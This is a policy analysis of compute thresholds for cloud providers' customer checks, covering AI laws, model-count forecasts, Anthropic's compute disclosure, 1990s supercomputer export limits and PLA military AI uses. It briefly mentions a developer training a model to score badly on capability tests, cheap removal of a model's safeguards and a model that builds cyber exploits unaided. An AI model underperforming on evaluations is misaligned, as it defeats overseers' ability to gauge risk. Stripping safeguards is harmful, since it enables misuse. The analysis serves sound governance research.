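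California's legislature tried to combine a compute threshold with a cost threshold. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, at first used only a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version that passed also required the compute to cost more than $100 million, as Pistillo and colleagues record. It separately covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington research institute, the bill would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers. The providers' duties would have included identifying customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, similar to the scheme Egan and Heim had proposed the year before.

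Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, and smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Newsom's request, described compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes.

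In 2025, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which again uses 10^26. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and the California Department of Technology must review that wording each year. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes two tiers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, while those that meet only the compute test have lighter duties.

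The legislature acknowledged that this left a gap. It wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, also used 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. Unusually, it counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier-AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

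California may now lower its threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November 2026. On 7 December legislators introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would reduce SB 53's threshold to 10^25 and place evaluators inside AI companies, according to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the bill.

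| Rule | Level (operations) | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Clusters of at least 10^20 operations per second | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | The Commission can designate models below the level | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million; separate test for distilled models | Signed with changes |
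| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| California AB 1 (2026) | 10^25 | Builds on SB 53 | Introduced |

None of these levels transfers directly to a know-your-customer scheme. Lawmakers chose them for duties such as testing a model or writing a safety plan, which take skilled staff and a lot of time. A customer check takes far less work, which is a reason to set the level lower than in a law on developers.

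### How many models and how many customers

Egan and Heim's first threshold would have covered only a handful of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly that number would grow. They projected the total compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on how it was divided in previous years. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90 percent confidence in each range. They expected each year to add more models than the one before.

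Epoch AI used a similar method, with assumptions about how much computing a dollar buys, how long training runs last and how compute is divided among models. It projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators must either handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. Its counts are less complete at thresholds far below the frontier, because many smaller models are undocumented or too obscure for its database.

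There should be fewer customers than models, because most developers train several models and some of the largest, including Google, train on their own chips. If every model above 10^26 came from a customer who rented its chips, and each customer trained three, 148 models would mean about 50 customers worldwide. Providers already run credit checks on large accounts, so they could easily check even several hundred customers. On these figures, the concern that checks would overwhelm providers is not a good argument against a threshold of 10^25.

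But this calculation counts only customers who train large models, while a provider would count all rented computing. At 40 percent utilisation, about 800 H100s running for a year perform 10^25 operations. A company could use that many to answer customers' questions or recommend films, without training a large model. Neither forecast includes such companies, and they could easily outnumber the frontier developers. Far fewer ordinary businesses would reach a threshold of 10^26, which takes about 8,000 H100s running for a year.

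### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the leading models took, because developers kept the figures secret. On 4 December Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations and that public estimates were typically too high. In many cases the models used "considerably less", according to the disclosure as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The totals include the compute for reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, so a reader can compare them with the threshold in SB 53.

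McCandlish said some of these models had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to IT之家, McCandlish said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms, and that progress might speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. McCandlish said Anthropic therefore thought regulators should consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of individual runs.

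When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large AI developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower level might affect Anthropic more than most other companies, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, but considered the difference reasonable. The recommendation is more credible because it appears to go against the company's interest. Still, the burden on Anthropic may be modest, since a company with high revenue and a large safety staff can take on new duties more easily than a smaller competitor.

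McCandlish also said that, because the rules relied on 10^26 alone, they had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) had reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

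The disclosure shows how far an outside estimate can stray. In the same LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's larger models, and its immediate successors. The old guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. The new one assumed 450 billion and 60. With the standard formula, the two sets of assumptions give:

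- 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens ≈ 3.0×10^26 operations
- 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion tokens ≈ 7.3×10^25 operations

Both figures had seemed plausible to outsiders, but they fall on opposite sides of 10^26. A list of models above that level would have included this one in November and dropped it in December.

Forecasts of model counts have the same problem, because they start from estimates of past training runs. If those estimates are also too high for other developers, fewer models have crossed 10^26 than the forecasters assumed, and the number may grow more slowly. Counts above 10^25 should change less, since a model whose estimate drops from 3×10^26 to 7×10^25 is still above that threshold. But Anthropic disclosed figures only for its own models and says it is unusually efficient, so the disclosure doesn't justify dividing other developers' estimates by four.

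The disclosure is also less of a problem for a customer check than for a law that covers individual models, because a single run above the threshold is enough to trigger a check on the customer. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, including Claude Fable 5.0, probably did exceed 10^26. Anthropic is already known to train frontier models. The disclosure matters because a less familiar customer might one day do the same with as little compute.

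That depends on whether Anthropic's methods spread. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 had the same effect as about tripling compute. A model as good as Fable 5.0 might originally have needed 3×10^26 operations and would now need about 10^26. This is informed speculation, but an advantage that large would almost close the gap between the two example developers, since the large one uses 3.3 times as much compute as the efficient one.

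### Chinese open-weight models

Several strong Chinese models already sit well below 10^25. Their developers published the number of active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate the compute for pre-training:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8×10^24 |
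| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 |

All three were among the best open-weight models when they were released. Each used about a third to a half of the compute in Anthropic's proposed threshold, and at most a twentieth of that in SB 53's. Their successors may have used more, but these examples show that a capable laboratory can produce a strong model without approaching 10^25.

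DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours provide a cross-check. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same speed for this kind of arithmetic but slower connections. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those hours come to 4×10^24 operations, so a provider working from chip-hours alone would have reached a figure about 20 percent above the one from the developer's formula. The reported hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, which a real bill would include.

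A government that wants to know only about the most capable models could reasonably accept a threshold that misses these, since they did not lead the field. But Egan and Heim also wanted to watch customers in countries of concern, and a Chinese laboratory renting chips for a model like these is close to the case they had in mind.

### Fixed levels, relative levels and other triggers

Everyone knows what a fixed level is, so providers can set up warnings and customers can plan around the requirement. Among the example customers, though, 10^26 misses the efficient developer, and 10^25 also catches the retailer.

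A regulator could instead define the threshold in relation to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as that run. Their median forecasts were fairly steady, at 14 to 16 newly covered models each year from 2025 to 2028. The rule suits anyone who thinks that the newest and least understood models pose the greatest danger.

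Its results depend heavily on the largest run. Suppose that run took 5×10^26 operations, roughly what outsiders estimated for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. The threshold would be 5×10^25, and providers would check both developers but not the retailer. Nesov guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 might take 1.5×10^27. If anyone completed a run of that size, the threshold would rise to 1.5×10^26 and providers would no longer check the efficient developer, though its model would be just as capable.

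Secrecy makes this worse because a regulator would need to know the size of the largest training run, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that public estimates can be several times too high. An overestimate would raise the threshold for everyone. Governments could require confidential reports from the leading developers, but a company that trains abroad on its own chips might not comply.

The threshold could also be set in dollars. Both developers would exceed SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold, since they spend about $700 million and $210 million, while the retailer spends only $35 million. But a fixed sum buys more operations as computing gets cheaper. At late 2023 prices, $100 million pays for about 2.9×10^25 operations. If prices fell to a third of that level, it would pay for 8.6×10^25, and the efficient developer would fall below the threshold, spending only $70 million. Better algorithms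 have a similar effect, because they reduce the operations a frontier model needs.

Lawmakers also have to decide how to combine the tests. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so its cost test could only shrink the group that the compute test had selected, and a developer efficient enough to stay under the compute threshold would have escaped. A second test reduces misses only if meeting either test is enough. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several measures of size besides training compute, including a company valuation above $10 billion, annual AI research spending above $500 million and more than 500 AI staff. Measures like these would easily cover Anthropic but would probably miss a new shell company set up to rent chips for somebody else.

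Capability comes closest to what governments care about. Test results used to be hard to compare over time because models soon reached the maximum score and researchers had to devise harder tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a statistical model that places AI models and tests on one scale, estimating a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each test. An AI model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty, so two AI models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The method makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute, so an efficient developer gets no advantage from using less compute.

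A regulator can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, which is too late for a customer check to help. The regulator could use the results to select developers for checks on their next training run, but this would miss an unknown customer's first frontier model. A developer might also train a model to score badly on the tests.

Pre-training loss is available earlier, because developers monitor it throughout the run. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, through which models learn to solve science problems and write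 code. A cloud provider also cannot see loss unless the customer reports it.

The table applies these rules to the training runs alone, for the two developers and the retailer.

| Rule | Large developer (2×10^26) | Efficient developer (6×10^25) | Retailer (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | Checked | **Miss** | Left alone |
| Fixed at 10^25 | Checked | Checked | **Over-capture** |
| A tenth of the largest run, if that took 5×10^26 | Checked | Checked | Left alone |
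| A tenth of the largest run, if that took 1.5×10^27 | Checked | **Miss** | Left alone |
| $100 million of compute at late 2023 prices | Checked | Checked | Left alone |
| $100 million of compute at a third of those prices | Checked | **Miss** | Left alone |
| Tests of the finished model | Checked after training | Checked after training | Left alone |

The relative rule and the cost test each work under one set of conditions and fail under another, even when customers do the same thing. A fixed level of 3×10^25 would also sort all three correctly today, and a regulator could at least see when it had stopped working. A fixed level is the most practical of these options for a provider that has to decide before training starts. Capability tests would be a useful addition for developers whose earlier models are already available.

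### Converting a developer's level into a provider's level

The legal thresholds all count the compute used to train a model, so a provider that counts everything a customer rents needs a higher threshold to catch the same models. Under Egan and Heim's multiple of two to four, a provider threshold of 10^26 corresponds to a training run of 2.5×10^25 to 5×10^25, which makes it stricter than SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

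By the same conversion, Anthropic's proposed 10^25 becomes a provider's threshold of 2×10^25 to 4×10^25. A laboratory training the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below that threshold, because its total use would be between 7×10^24 and 1.3×10^25. To be sure of checking such a customer, a provider would need a threshold of about 6×10^24. A company that rented 500 H100s for a year at 40 percent utilisation would cross that level, whatever it used them for.

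## How supercomputer export limits were set against military risk

A threshold aimed at a foreign military has to start from how much computing the military's work takes and how much it can get without American help, while a threshold for frontier models can be based on how much computing the leading AI companies use. The United States tried to estimate both military amounts in the 1990s, when it limited exports of high-performance computers, then often called supercomputers.

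### From named machines to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Neither government published the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

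MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated it from a computer's hardware, with an adjustment for the length of the numbers it worked on, so they could rate a machine without running any software. Like TPP, it measured speed rather than the total number of operations performed. A computer rated at 10,000 MTOPS could in theory perform 10^10 operations per second. One H100 performs about 100,000 times as many, though on shorter numbers, which MTOPS weighted less.

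Ordinary products soon caught up with the limit. When Bill Clinton made his first visit to Silicon Valley after the 1992 election, a Silicon Graphics employee asked him to raise it because the company's workstations now exceeded it. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS but agreed on 1,500 in talks with Japan, and the new limit took effect in 1994. A year later, the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the Stanford study to provide a sounder basis for the next limit.

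### The lower bound

Goodman and colleagues argued that a limit makes sense only if some important military work needs a powerful computer, some hostile country is capable of doing that work, and the exporting governments can keep that country from getting the computer. They used the last condition to find the lowest sensible limit, and the military work to find the highest.

For the lower bound, they looked for the most powerful computer that nobody could realistically keep track of. They thought a model became harder to control as it got smaller, cheaper and older, as more units sold, and as more of them passed through dealers. Upgrades were a particular problem. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the small one and add processors later without telling the manufacturer.

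They assumed that exports of a computer model could no longer be controlled about two years after its release, when a second-hand market had developed. They also checked whether Russia, China or India could build something faster at home, because a limit below what those countries could build would achieve nothing. None of them could, so the lower bound for the limit was based on the Western machines that could no longer be controlled. They put it at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

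### The upper bound

Some important military applications needed more computing power than was available from computers whose export could not be controlled. The upper bound for the export limit was the computing power needed by the least demanding of these applications. A higher limit would let a foreign military buy a computer powerful enough for that application.

To find these minimums, the team asked people who ran American military programs to name the smallest computer that would still do the job, then looked up its rating. Most of them found the question unfamiliar, since engineers usually want a bigger computer. The Defense Department had data on about 700 applications, but most of it described the machines people used or hoped to buy. The team had three months for the whole study, so it could interview staff from only a small fraction of these projects.

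A project can use a far more powerful computer than it needs. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough.

Here are some of the minimums that the study reported, compared with the lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS:

| Application | Least computing power needed (MTOPS) | Could a 1995 limit protect it? |
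|---|---|---|
| Designing a first-generation nuclear weapon | Under 1,500; a personal computer is enough | No |
| Designing a more advanced nuclear weapon | At least 1,500, plus data from nuclear tests | No |
| Breaking a code by trying every key | No firm minimum, because many small computers can share the work | No |
| Detecting anti-ship missiles with a ship's infrared sensors | About 7,400 | Yes |
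| Modelling the seabed for submarine detection in shallow water | 8,000 to 9,600 | Yes |
| Forecasting weather for military operations in 45 km detail | More than 10,000 | Yes |

The study found that nuclear weapons and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls, could no longer justify a particular limit. More than two-thirds of the weapons research and development applications with available data could also run on computers whose export could not be controlled. The best remaining argument for a limit came from computers that the armed forces used in operations, such as those that processed radar signals in an aircraft. Nearly all of these needed at least 7,000 MTOPS because they had to produce an answer within seconds and fit into a small space.

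### Choosing a limit between the bounds

In 1995, the limit could be set between the lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS and about 7,000 MTOPS, where the first important group of applications began. A government that wanted to control everything it could would choose the bottom of that range. One that cared more about exports could go up to 7,000, since few applications fell in between. The study found no good reason to raise the limit from 7,000 to 10,000, which would have put the submarine and missile applications below the limit for a small gain in sales.

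The upper bound of this range was only 1.7 times the lower bound, which the study expected to pass 7,000 by 1997. After that, a limit could still protect applications that needed 10,000 or more, but not for long. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted the government to repeat the calculation at least once a year.

The method also failed if the bounds crossed, meaning that uncontrollable computers had become powerful enough for all the military work that mattered. No limit could then be both enforceable and useful. Goodman and colleagues expected new applications that needed the most powerful computers to keep appearing, but they conceded that this might not happen in every field.

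### Tiers and rising limits

President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect the following January. They divided the world into four tiers, based on each country's weapons programs, its own export controls and its relations with the United States, among other things. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the office that audits the government for Congress, describes them:

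| Tier | Examples | Exports that needed a licence in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users, or 2,000 for military users and weapons work |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | Virtually all computers |

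The 7,000 limit matched the top of the Stanford range. The 2,000 limit was well below the level that was controllable according to the study, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. Because the limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian, an exporter had to know who the customer was before it could tell whether it needed a licence. Some officials and companies told GAO that exporters lacked the information to make that distinction, especially in China. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences.

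Congress responded with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country and gave the government ten days to object. The President could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months.

The limits kept rising anyway. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The table gives the level above which a sale to China or Russia needed a licence, and the date each change was agreed or announced, except for the 1994 change.

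| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | A common definition to replace the list of named machines |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Export promotion, and workstations that had outgrown the old limit |
| October 1995 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Machines up to 7,000 would be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Wide availability |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Wide availability |
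| August 2000 | 28,000 | Wide availability |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left and wanted to end the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A new Intel chip that would bring a popular 32-processor server to this level |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, roughly doubling each year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about the level that the Stanford team had hoped nine years earlier to keep from foreign navies.

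Nearly all the government's reasons for raising the limit concerned what was on the market. A limit of 190,000 was above almost every military requirement in the 1995 study, including several for systems that did not exist yet. The government was therefore raising the limit to keep up with the lower bound, set by the computers available, and had largely stopped considering the upper bound, set by military requirements. The Stanford method allows this only if new military applications have appeared above the new limit, and someone has to identify them.

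### GAO's criticisms and the replies

GAO had two main complaints about the Stanford study. First, GAO found no data to support the study's claim that computers below a certain level were uncontrollable. For example, the study said that a manufacturer might lose track of a model after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales, and it never estimated what better tracking would cost. Second, the study described only American uses of these computers, although its sponsors had asked what countries of concern could do with them.

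Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect enough information on foreign military computing to answer that question. The Stanford study had recommended collecting more. The Defense Department replied that the study was only one of its sources and that it had considered the security risks. GAO answered that nobody had done a threat assessment, and that officials repeatedly cited the study when asked to justify their decision.

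The Commerce Department defended the new limits by saying that computing power was secondary in much military work, and that access to a fast computer would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. GAO asked for the research behind these claims and received none. It also pointed out that the Defense Department, in its own list of critical technologies, treated high-performance computing as essential to modern warfare.

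GAO and the Stanford team also disagreed about availability. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because American companies dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Commerce called testing for foreign availability a relic of the Cold War. Both GAO and the Stanford team could have been right, because GAO asked whether China could buy from non-American suppliers, while the Stanford team mostly asked whether American machines would get past the controls through dealers and second-hand sales. The government had little evidence on whether that was happening, and agencies gave GAO no examples of a country secretly upgrading an American computer past the limit.

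In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They had trouble finding applications that were extremely important, that a hostile country would pursue, and that a limit could seriously delay. To account for upgrades, they proposed judging each computer by the highest speed it could reach, whatever its configuration when sold.

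In a later review, also called *Export Controls*, GAO said it could not assess the next round of limits, from July 1999, because the government had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". This seems to me the most damaging of its criticisms, since those two terms determined the lower bound, which by then was determining the limit.

### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

MTOPS suited supercomputers that were single machines. By the mid-1990s, engineers could connect ordinary workstations into a cluster and divide a problem between them. An exporter could legally sell every part of a cluster, and the rules had no approved way to calculate a rating for the whole.

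In 1995 Goodman and colleagues could still disregard clusters, because slow connections made them bad at many military tasks. In one experiment, researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations rated at about 40 MTOPS each. All 16 had a combined rating of about 640 MTOPS, but they took four times as long as a single-processor Cray rated at 500. Slow connections mattered less for codebreaking, because each computer could test its own share of the keys without waiting for the others.

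Better networks then made clusters useful for much more. Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and the research institute CSIS all recommended dropping MTOPS. GAO objected that it ignored memory and the connections between processors. CSIS thought no measure of hardware could make the controls effective any longer. Some proposed restricting fast network equipment instead, but other countries sold much of it cheaply. Congress kept the controls, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the rules Congress had passed for fiscal year 1998.

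In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, approved a new metric called adjusted peak performance. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and expresses the result in weighted trillions per second. The United States adopted it in 2006. The new metric still measured peak speed, and it would be a poor guide to AI computing because it leaves out operations on the 16-bit or 8-bit numbers that developers use to train most models.

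### What carries over to rented AI computing

The supercomputer cases support Heim and Egan's argument that rented computing is easier to take away than a shipped machine. Russia obtained more than a dozen IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory without the required licences, and agreed to move them to a nearby commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. A Sun Microsystems computer found at a Chinese military research institute in 1997 was returned to the United States. A cloud company can end a rental the same day without a foreign government's agreement.

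Inspections had a similar weakness because they did not establish what a computer was being used for. American officials could visit, if the host country let them in, to confirm that the computer was where the exporter had said. But staff at US nuclear laboratories told GAO that a computer's use was easy to hide. A cloud company already knows where its chips are, and it controls every upgrade because it supplies the extra chips, but it has only partial evidence of what the customer is doing with them.

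Clusters are also less of a problem for a provider that counts total use, since it can add up chip-hours as easily for a thousand ordinary chips as for one large machine. They are harder to track when a customer rents from several companies. A limit on total operations also covers long runs on slower computers, which the old speed limits missed. The Stanford study found that engineers could do most weapons research this way if they were willing to wait.

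The lower bound needs a new definition for rentals, because a provider can see even the smallest one. It should depend on how much computing a foreign military could get elsewhere, from its own chips or from a provider that does not check its customers. Egan and Heim rely on this idea when they say that a small rental gives a Chinese user nothing it could not get at home. GAO's criticism applies to them as well, because their argument needs an estimate of the computing available in China, which they did not provide.

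Their proposal also lacks an upper bound for the military aim. The supercomputer history suggests that a single figure would be hard to defend, because the computing power a project needs depends on what else its owner has. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programs because they had just gathered data from nuclear tests. An open-weight model gives the example institute a similar head start.

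The old list of applications does not provide the missing figure either. The operational systems that gave the strongest case for the limits mostly had to sit inside a ship or an aircraft, where a rented data centre is of little use. Design work could move to the cloud, but it needed very little computing by the standards of AI training. One submarine project in the Stanford study needed at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each on a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS. Even at the machine's full theoretical speed, 2,000 runs come to no more than about 3×10^18 operations, and 10^26 is some 30 million times larger.

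## Military uses a training threshold catches and misses

The US government describes the military danger of rented AI computing only in broad terms. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) tightened its chip controls, it said that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It was concerned about both supercomputing and AI models that improve the design and use of weapons. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation, and covers running a model as well as training one. A regulator setting a threshold has to translate these dangers into numbers of operations.

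### What the Chinese military asks for

Some of the best public evidence comes from procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to recognise targets in satellite images, identify submarines by sonar, generate deepfakes and control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which makes it hard to train anything like a frontier model.

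The sample leans towards small projects, though. The PLA published these requests partly to attract companies that had not worked with it before. Classified projects are missing, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. A request also doesn't prove that anyone delivered the product. However, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that defence companies have won contracts to build AI tools for the PLA.

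The PLA has also requested existing language models. Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025) reports a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, command groups of unmanned vehicles and support propaganda. In these cases the PLA wanted a model that somebody else had already trained, so there was no large PLA training run for a cloud provider to notice.

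### How much computing each use takes

The estimates below are rough, and several depend on assumptions about the size of a typical job. Most are so far from 10^25 or 10^26 that a tenfold error would change little.

Training a general-purpose model takes by far the most computing in a single job. DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3.3×10^24 operations, worth roughly $12 million at the late 2023 prices used for the example customers. Details published by Zhipu, a Chinese developer on the Entity List, suggest that its 2025 model GLM-4.5 needed about 4.4×10^24. Zhipu's newer models are more worrying. According to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, an American AI developer found in September 2026 that the latest one could, on its own, build complete cyber exploits, which are programs that break into computers through software flaws.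 It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Adapting a finished model is far cheaper. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on ChatBIT, a system for military intelligence and decision-making. Six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built it from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They used 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record had 1,000 tokens and the researchers went through the set three times, the standard formula gives:

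6 × 13 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 2.3×10^19 operations

That is about 16 hours on one H100, or $80. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the amount of data a drop in the ocean and doubted that it had achieved much. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, so ChatBIT is better evidence of how little an adaptation can cost than of how useful one is. Other changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, cost more and clearly matter. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the price of doing this to Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of compute, which would have bought about 10^21 operations in late 2023.

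Some adaptation uses almost no rented chips because the compute-heavy part happens on an AI company's own servers. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military software, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The trained model could run entirely inside military networks. A cloud company's customer check would not cover the summarising step, because the unit was using a model rather than renting chips.

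Narrow models for targeting are smaller still. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites the Zhousidun dataset, which somebody in China created to train a model to find radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. The usual formula for language models doesn't work for images, because an image model uses each parameter many times on a single picture. Suppose a model takes 80 billion operations to process one image and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 100,000 images, 100 times each, takes 2.4×10^18 operations, or less than two hours on an H100. At the same rate per image, a facial recognition system trained on 300 million images, ten times each, would take about 7×10^20 operations.

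Large-scale inference takes more compute because it runs continuously. McFaul and Bresnick report that the PLA has asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that would use DeepSeek and similar models for what the PLA called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In autumn 2026, someone broke into several South Korean banks with a similar tool, a Chinese open-source program for finding security flaws that was powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

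Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3. A thousand copies of the model, each processing 100 tokens a second continuously, would perform about 2.3×10^23 operations in a year. An intelligence agency that used it to read ten million 1,000-token documents a day would need a similar amount. Chips often achieve low utilisation during inference, and at 10 percent the thousand copies would occupy about 75 H100s. A provider that assumed 40 percent utilisation would overestimate the year's total at nearly 10^24 operations. Even by that estimate, the customer would need over 100,000 copies to reach 10^26 in a year.

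Unlike AI training, physics simulations of a nuclear explosion or the air around a hypersonic missile generally use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. An H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A provider that treated a simulation as AI training would therefore overstate the number of operations the simulation used at least fifteenfold.

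In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster, where one core-hour is an hour's use of one core of an ordinary processor. At 50 billion operations per second for each core, that is about 1.8×10^21 operations. The unit also wanted access to Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. It did not give a purpose in its request, but hypersonic design could plausibly need a similar amount of computing. A simulation that divides the air into a billion cells and performs 5,000 operations on each cell at each of a million steps takes 5×10^18 operations, so a thousand such simulations take 5×10^21.

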